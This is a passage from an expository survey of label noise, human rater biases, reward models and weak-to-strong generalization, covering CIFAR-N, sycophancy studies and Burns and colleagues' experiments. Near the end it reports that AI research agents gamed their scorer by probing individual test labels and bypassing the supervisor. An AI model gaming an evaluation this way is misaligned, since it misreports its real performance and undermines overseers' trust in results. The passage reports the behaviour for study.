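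Newer losses relax some of these conditions. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes how to make any positive loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all classes, and how to offset the slow learning of symmetric losses by combining them with cross-entropy. It also covers asymmetric losses, which tolerate more general kinds of noise as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. The graders' marks are 76% correct overall, but that isn't enough, because the condition has to hold for each kind of input. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a general method for turning non-symmetric losses into symmetric ones, with promising results on symmetric, class-conditional and natural errors. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee extends to class-conditional errors for some symmetric losses, including mean absolute error, if the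 best model has a loss of zero on clean data and each class gets its right label more often than any single wrong one.

Other methods try to estimate a matrix for each input. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one that builds its estimate from "distilled" examples, whose true class it first infers from the noisy data. For the long, wrong answers, this inference would tend to match the graders' verdict, so the estimate would be based on their mistake. The survey also covers gold loss correction, which uses a small set of clean labels and can avoid this problem if the set includes the inputs that evaluators misjudge.

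Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, extended Feldman's model of common and rare kinds of example to noisy labels. He assumes that a network that memorizes the labels for a kind of input predicts those labels in the same proportions, as Nakkiran and Bansal's network did with its mislabelled cats. In his analysis, wrong labels do more damage on common inputs than on rare ones, but loss correction very probably repairs the damage on common inputs. On rare inputs, loss correction has a substantial chance of making predictions worse than simple memorization would.

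Suppose there are two classes, 20% of labels are wrong at random, and one kind of input appears three times. There is about a 10% chance that at least two of its three labels are wrong. If exactly two are, a network that memorizes them gives the wrong class a probability of 0.67. Loss correction with the true error rate raises this to 0.78, because the correction assumes that only a fifth of the labels are wrong and so treats the majority as even more reliable. If the input appeared 15 times, the chance of a wrong majority would be only 0.4%. Liu adds that the error rate may be higher for rare inputs, since they are harder for people to recognize, in which case the three-label calculation would understate the problem.

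Clothing1M has a million pictures with noisy labels from shops, and Patrini and colleagues also had 50,000 pictures with clean labels. They estimated the noise matrix from pictures that had both kinds of label. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 clean pictures alone gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the corrected network on them gave 80.4%. Wei and colleagues also tested negative smoothing on Clothing1M and on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR datasets with real human labelling errors.

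## How human evaluators err

Researchers have mostly tested noise-robust losses and loss correction on errors they generated to fit the methods' assumptions. To see how people's errors differ, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021).

### Three workers for every picture

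For CIFAR-10N, three workers independently labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, earning three cents for every ten pictures. A single worker's labels differed from the official ones about 18% of the time. Taking the majority of the three labels lowered the error rate only to 9%. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each picture, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

The majority vote would have been more accurate if the workers' errors had been random. If every worker had an 18% chance of mislabeling any picture and chose evenly among the nine wrong classes, a vote of three would be wrong about 6% of the time, and all three workers would agree on the same wrong class for only three or four pictures in the whole set. But 60.27% of the pictures got three identical labels and only 59.79% got three correct ones, so all three workers agreed on a wrong label for about 240 pictures. The official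 label may be wrong for some of these.

Workers mostly confused classes that look alike. They mixed up trucks and automobiles far more often than any other pair, at a rate of about 25% to 30%, and when they mislabeled an animal, they usually chose another animal. In CIFAR-100N, they gave about 20% of the snakes and worms each other's label.

A class-conditional matrix can describe such confusions, but it treats all pictures of a class alike. To test this assumption, Wei and colleagues used the internal features of a network trained on correct labels to sort each class into five clusters of similar pictures. If errors depended only on the true class, all five clusters of deer would have the same mix of wrong labels. The mixes differed clearly between clusters, but not when the researchers generated errors from the average matrix. A statistical test rejected the class-only model with a p-value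 of about 10⁻³⁶. That value is too small because the test used ten altered versions of the same pictures, and it doesn't measure how strongly the errors depend on the picture.

Wei and colleagues trained networks on the human labels and on labels with simulated errors that confused the classes at the same rates. The table shows how many points lower each method's test accuracy was with human errors than with simulated ones. A minus sign means that the method did better with human errors.

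| Method | CIFAR-10N, one worker's labels (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Forward correction | 4.8 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Negative label smoothing | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Early-learning regularization | −0.8 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Divide-Mix | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The set of worst labels uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so it contains more errors than any real labeller's work. Ordinary training with cross-entropy reached 77.7% accuracy on this set, against 92.9% on clean labels. DivideMix, which uses two networks to pick out suspicious labels and then learns from those pictures without trusting their labels, still reached 92.6%. On CIFAR-10, real errors did more harm than simulated ones to ordinary training and to a correction that assumes class-conditional noise. On CIFAR-100,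 whether the errors were real or simulated made little difference.

Networks also memorized human labelling errors more easily than simulated ones. Wei and colleagues measured this by counting how often a network became more than 95% confident in a wrong class. They attribute the difference to people mislabelling pictures that are misleading or ambiguous. Merdjanovska and colleagues found much the same when language models learned from real errors in labelling names.

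### Slips, disagreement and shared bias

The CIFAR labels contain three kinds of error, and collecting more labels affects each differently. A slip is an accident, such as clicking "ship" under a picture of a horse. Apart from confusions between similar classes, wrong labels in CIFAR-10N were rare and fairly evenly spread, as slips would be.

Real disagreement arises when a question has no single right answer. Some CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Both are in the picture, so whether "man" counts as an error depends on how the task is defined.

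A shared bias leads most people to make the same mistake. In CIFAR-100N, workers gave pictures of streetcars, shrews and pine trees a particular wrong label more often than the right one. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some probably look like something else to most people.

The table shows how a majority vote affects each kind of error, with invented rates.

| Kind of error | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
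|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: each rater clicks wrongly one time in ten | 10% wrong | 0.9% wrong | Almost never wrong |
| Disagreement: 60% of people prefer the shorter answer | 60% choose it | 68% choose it | 98% choose it |
| Shared bias: 70% of people believe the false answer | 70% wrong | 84% wrong | Almost always wrong |

Taking the majority label from more raters removes accidental errors. It also hides disagreement, because a preference held by 60% of people produces nearly the same labels as one held by everybody, and it makes a shared bias look like certainty.

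### Mistakes in standard test sets

Test sets contain errors of all three kinds. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag examples whose label disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a random sample. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

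| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% (estimate) |
| QuickDraw sketches | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% (estimate) |

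The other three sets had error rates between 1% and 1.6%, and the average over all ten was 3.3%. Workers upheld the original label in about half of the flagged cases.

These rates are minimums because they count only errors among the examples that the algorithm flagged. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample that included unflagged pictures, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged pictures, which puts ImageNet's overall error rate closer to 20%. But more than half of these problem pictures fitted both the given label and another one. The experts would have replaced the label on only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures.

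Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether models repeat the errors. They ranked 34 ImageNet models on the pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label, first by the original labels and then by the corrected ones. The large model NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. None of the models had trained on these pictures, so the larger ones could not have memorized the labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' regular mistakes better, though they say tuning models on this same set could also explain the result.

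The selection method may explain part of the reversal. The algorithm flagged pictures whose labels differed from the predictions of one model, ResNet-50. Models that resemble ResNet-50 should therefore do badly on the original labels and well on the corrected ones, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The result is evidence that some errors are predictable, but the change in rank probably overstates how much more the larger models learn from them.

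### Which of two answers is better

Developers train AI assistants partly on comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, also called a preference model, then learns to predict the choices by giving each response a score *r*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as rewards.

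Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters preferred different responses, and at least one had a clear preference, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Agreement was higher in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), where pairs of annotators judging short stories made the same choice 77% to 85% of the time.

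Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt, which suggests that most were not evaluator errors. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Factual errors and other defects in the responses contributed to only 14% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

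Reward models hide disagreement among raters. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on majority votes, the models scored one response above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't fix the problem, even though those votes show the split.

Careless or unstable judgments don't necessarily cancel out either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only made random mistakes, removing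 them would have made the ratings less noisy without shifting them so far.

### What raters favour besides quality

Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors are "regular" and "compactly describable" implies that a short list of features should predict much of what raters choose. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how far this is possible on 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 mark which response in each pair was, for example, more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views, using 23 features in all. The prediction was then

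$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \cdots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

where *φᵢ* is 1 if *A* has more of feature *i*, −1 if *B* does and 0 if they are equal, and *αᵢ* is the weight of the feature. This formula predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%.

No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response with the strongest feature would win about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. But small biases add up, and a response with five features of that strength would win 77% of the time.

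Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find the features in seven datasets instead of choosing them beforehand. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The two responses in a pair typically differed noticeably in only four features. On average, predictions from these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

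These are the most direct measurements of how regular human judgments are, but they don't measure how much of that regularity is error. For example, raters may reward clear structure because it makes an answer more useful. The reward models were also far from perfect, so much of what raters chose was not predictable by any of these methods.

Some of the regularities look unintended. After allowing for length, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points in LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots. A refusal lowered it by 31 points. In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, and among Reddit users a definite answer raised it by 8. In the case of refusals, knowing the feature was enough to correct much of the error. When the researchers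 relabelled the LMArena comparisons in which users had voted for harmful answers over refusals, a model trained on the data improved by 37% on a safety test and did no worse overall.

The same feature can have opposite effects on different groups of raters. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, while hh-rlhf raters disliked them. The hh-rlhf raters also preferred responses that declined violent or illegal requests, unlike LMArena users. A bias shared within one group may therefore cancel out or produce contradictory training signals when developers mix datasets.

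The evidence on length is also mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects findings that length distorts human preferences, and *Dataset Featurization* (2025) lists "is longer and more detailed" among the strongest predictors in a dataset of Reddit votes. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the preferred responses in hh-rlhf average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. The story judges in *Rubric Curriculum RL* showed no significant preference for longer or shorter texts. Biases can also differ between annotators, so *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates a separate one for each. It also reports that a bias towards a second feature remains after correcting for length.

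### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, is the bias that most directly puts approval in conflict with truth. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response evaluators preferred in the hh-rlhf dataset, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

They then tested directly whether people prefer truth to agreement, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowd workers chose between a response that explained why the user was wrong and one that convincingly agreed. Five workers judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. To make the test hard, the researchers had used a preference model to select the most persuasive of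 4,096 sycophantic responses. The workers were misled by arguments they couldn't check, not by flattery, since they weren't the users who held the misconceptions. More raters of the same kind would have had the same difficulty.

Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The model matched the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often evaluators preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset with annotators from five countries.

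| Claims by the user | hh-rlhf | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral claims, so the preference that Sharma and colleagues found there may be largely reasonable. LMArena users, however, favoured agreement most where it was least appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not generally prefer flattery, and that the preference depends on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. They add that a model could still learn to agree too broadly from data in which users are mostly right, because agreeing with them then usually earns the higher reward.

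### What a reward model takes from the labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this a reward model picks up. It compared two open-source reward models, one trained on hh-rlhf and other datasets and one trained only on the other datasets. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features, of which only helpfulness and harmlessness were intended. *SEAL* then estimated each "feature imprint", the difference in the reward model's score between responses with and without a feature, all else being equal.

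Training on hh-rlhf raised the imprint of harmlessness, meaning how strongly the model rewards it, from −0.85 to 2.09 on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still more than a third of the imprint of harmlessness. Rewriting responses in a different tone without changing their meaning reduced the model's agreement with the human choices from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 12% or 13% when the rewriting changed how positive a response sounded.

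Even on its training pairs, the reward model gave the higher score 26% of the time to the response that people had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the human choice and the newly trained one did not. The model therefore did not simply copy its raters' verdicts, unlike a network that fits every label.

The disagreements were not random. GPT-4 Turbo could separate the two responses by helpfulness or harmlessness in only 27% of pairs. Among those, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models had also agreed with that choice, and 34% of the time when neither had. Revel and colleagues think that human choices between nearly identical responses are partly to blame. If so, the reward models did not learn these mistakes, as expected if training averages them out. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models are all language models trained on large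 amounts of text, and they may share a bias. Only a check by someone without that bias could show whether the people or the models were right about those pairs.

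## Whether a stronger model copies a weaker supervisor's mistakes

Nobody knows how often the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied was right when it disagreed with its human raters. Researchers can answer this kind of question by replacing the human raters with a small AI model on tasks with known answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

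### A small model as the teacher

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model on part of a dataset with correct labels. This supervisor then labelled another part, making some mistakes. A larger pretrained model, the student, trained on the supervisor's labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

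$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches its ceiling has a PGR of 100%. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. For the student, Burns and colleagues added one trainable layer to a vision transformer pretrained on pictures without labels. It reached 74.9% with correct labels, its ceiling, and 64.2% with AlexNet's, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, or 41.5%. A smaller student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

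### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The 22 language datasets were recast as yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. The models also had to find the best move in a chess position and, in the reward-modelling task, predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

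| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | Recovery falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

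Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but on chess, some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Chess results improved when Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each of which labelled data for a slightly larger one. The chain helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

The reward-modelling figure is hard to interpret because the "correct" labels are human choices, including any biases the raters had. A student that judged responses better than the raters would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 points when the student first trained to predict the text of the responses, without seeing which ones people preferred.

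### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the supervisor's labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This follows from the earlier result that the lowest loss reproduces the labeller's answers, provided the student can represent them. The supervisor is a fixed model that always gives the same input the same label, so all its mistakes are predictable with enough data. The students' gains therefore depend on limited data and short training (one epoch for reward modelling and two for the language tasks).

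When the two models were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the fall could not have come from memorizing individual labels. The student had learned much of the task and then began to learn patterns in the supervisor's mistakes.

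Stopping each run at its best point raised recovery by about 5 points on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised recovery by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues call stopping at the best point cheating, because finding that point requires the true labels.

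They also counted how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, so any agreement above that level means the two gave the same wrong answer to some questions. Agreement was often noticeably above that level on all three tasks. Some of these shared errors may come from questions that are hard for both models, but that can't explain the fall in accuracy during training.

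Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when training data are limited.

Fine-tuning on the faulty labels also improved the student's internal features. On a subset of the language tasks, a single layer trained with correct labels on the original model's features reached an average accuracy of 72%. After the model was fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels, a new layer trained the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. The student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than 78%. Liu and Lu's clock-arithmetic networks also held information that their outputs did not fully reflect.

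### The confidence loss

To stop the student from copying errors, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards it for trusting its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, *f* is the student's probability for "yes", and *f_w* is the supervisor's. *f̂* is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set so that half of each batch counts as "yes". The weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training.

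The formula is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)*f_w* + α*f̂*. Suppose the true answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.7. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.1. With α at 0.75 and the student's 0.7 rounded up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.78, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes". For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, the target always favours the student's answer, and the supervisor's label can only reduce how strongly.

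The confidence loss resembles early-learning regularization, which holds a network to its own earlier outputs. Both rely on the network's own answers being mostly better than the labels, which is often true of a large pretrained model with a small supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with it, as expected if their own answers were little better than the supervisor's.

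Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping their training at the ideal moment then improved their results by only about 5 points instead of 15. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. But the rounding rule assumes the trainer knows how many answers should be "yes", and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

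Burns and colleagues tried standard remedies for label noise (generalized cross-entropy, stronger weight decay and dropout) and found no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, though they did not tune these methods fully. Generalized cross-entropy is not guaranteed to work when errors depend on the input, as the supervisor's do.

### Errors that are easy to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the type of error while keeping the error rate the same. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used all of them, so it could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes.

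They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

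Fine-tuned language models showed the same contrast. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with equal error rates by flipping the labels of random questions, of the longest or shortest questions, or of those on which the ceiling model was most or least sure. Recovery varied widely between the sets. With random errors, students often improved throughout training, but they learned errors on the longest questions much faster than a real supervisor's mistakes. One would expect a network to learn the invented graders' habit of passing long answers in the same way.

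In the most extreme test, every question came with an added sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating that judgment. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The added sentence let the student reliably predict what its supervisor would say, as Christiano's human simulator can.

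### Which errors pass to the student

*From Linear to Nonlinear (2025)* summarizes earlier theory, according to which students improve on their supervisors when they cannot fit the supervisors' mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse the simplest case, a student that learns the function closest to its labels from a limited family, measured by squared error. The supervisor's error has a part that the student can represent, *e*₁, and a part that it can't, *e*₂. With unlimited data,

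$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_1\rVert^2 + \lVert e_2\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student's error} = A + \lVert e_1\rVert^2$$

where *A* is the error that the student would have after training on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor if the part it can't represent is larger than *A*. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. An *A* of 2 and an error with parts of 4 and 1 would give these figures, depending on which part the student can represent. A supervisor with more errors can therefore be the better teacher, if its errors are of a kind the student can't learn.

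Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine whether the student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and student, but the student beats its supervisor in one and does worse in the other. Without some correct labels, any method for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A modest number of correct labels can be enough, and how many are needed depends on the number of supervisors to choose from, not on the student's complexity. These results are for linear learners and don't cover fine-tuning a whole network.

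Large language models can represent far more than their supervisors, so a limited family of functions is not an obvious explanation for why they outperform them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other advantages theorists have given the student, such as heavier regularization or stopping training before it absorbs all the supervisor's errors. According to Yao, Wang and colleagues in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), pretraining matters most for language models. They tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Models from early in pretraining failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued.

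Their theory gives a reason for both the gain and its limit. Let *w* be the student's weights and *v* the weights that would give the right answers. If *w* is already close enough to *v*, then

$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\lVert w-v\rVert^2 - \varphi\lVert w-v\rVert$$

where *L* is the loss on the supervisor's labels, μ measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards *v*, and φ limits how far the supervisor's mistakes can distort that pull. Gradient descent moves the student towards the right answers whenever the left-hand side is positive, which the inequality guarantees while the distance to *v* is more than φ/μ. Closer in, the supervisor's mistakes can cancel the pull, so accuracy improves and then levels off. In this account, pretraining is what brings the student close enough to *v* to start. Yao and colleagues assume a task that a student can't learn from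 scratch even with correct labels, so their proof partly builds in the need for pretraining, but the checkpoint results don't depend on that assumption.

### Where the analogy with people fails

A small model's mistakes come mostly from a lack of ability, while people's also come from shared biases. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much better than a small model's. Burns and colleagues consider this a major weakness of their analogy, one that may make their results look too good. The test that stated the supervisor's verdict in the question suggests how much recovery could fall if the supervisor were easy to imitate.

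Many of the answers were probably also in the students' pretraining text, since people have discussed similar questions online. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students had no training on classification labels before AlexNet's.

The researchers also had the correct labels and checked their methods against them many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process. Someone supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer could not choose a loss or a value for α this way. Burns and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of their reward models. They did not train another model to earn high scores from them, which would have shown whether the remaining errors were exploitable.

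### Later tests and methods

Later work has broadly confirmed that students can outperform weaker supervisors, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts (2025)* reports. But according to *Trust Functions (2026)*, these students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and confidently wrong labels can disrupt their training when the data differ from the supervisor's training data. That paper proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2025)* emphasizes finding out whether the student already knows the answer.

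*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses several weak supervisors whose errors differ, and extends the method from classifying text to writing it. Using several supervisors, like taking a majority vote among human raters, can correct only the mistakes they don't share.

Trusting the student more can also stop it from learning what the supervisor is meant to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization (2024)* used weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a style of answering without lowering its accuracy. The researchers couldn't change the loss in OpenAI's model, so they replaced the confidence loss by pairing each weak answer with one from the strong model. Accuracy rose, but the model picked up less of the style. Using a chain of models gave some protection but still damaged the strong model too much.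 *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories (2025)* warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass on its misalignment in the same way as its errors, but does not test this.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported much higher recovery. The team used two small open models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods for five days and recovered 97%.

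One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each comparison. It then combines the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion before fine-tuning. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right about 60% of such comparisons, the probability that A is better is

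$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the method keeps A as the more likely answer. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.17 and B wins. The supervisor's labels alone can't show how often it is right. The method gets that information from the student's pretraining, so it works only as well as the student's initial opinions.

The agents' results partly reflect how they were tested. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the true labels, so the test set in effect helped to choose the methods. Some agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, some ignored the supervisor and ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says in its summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it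 detected and disqualified such entries. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, where its untrained answers were much weaker.

Wen and colleagues also tested a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system, using the method that had recovered 78%. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Before fine-tuning, the model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues had only asked it for a one-word choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have revealed stronger preferences.

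## How a wrong reward differs from a wrong label

Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of a reward model, which cannot predict what happens when another model trains to earn its rewards. In supervised learning, the wrong labels are attached to fixed examples. A dog labelled "airplane" comes up once per epoch however the network behaves, and a training set with 2% wrong labels still has 2% at the end. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses that the verifier scores, so its behaviour determines which of the verifier's mistakes occur and how often. If the verifier mistakenly rewards a response, training makes that response more probable, and the mistake may become more common in the next round.

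### Errors that ignore the response

Not every mistake spreads this way. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to the responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts a wrong response with probability *a*, its false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability *b*, its false-negative rate. These rates are the same for every response. A right response then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the gap between them is

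$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

An imperfect verifier gives a reward of 1 to wrong responses with probability *a* and a reward of 0 to right ones with probability *b*. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, right responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The gap between them, *J*, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the average observed reward as *J* times the true reward plus *a*. Because *a* is the same for every response, the errors on average multiply the learning signal by *J* without changing its direction.

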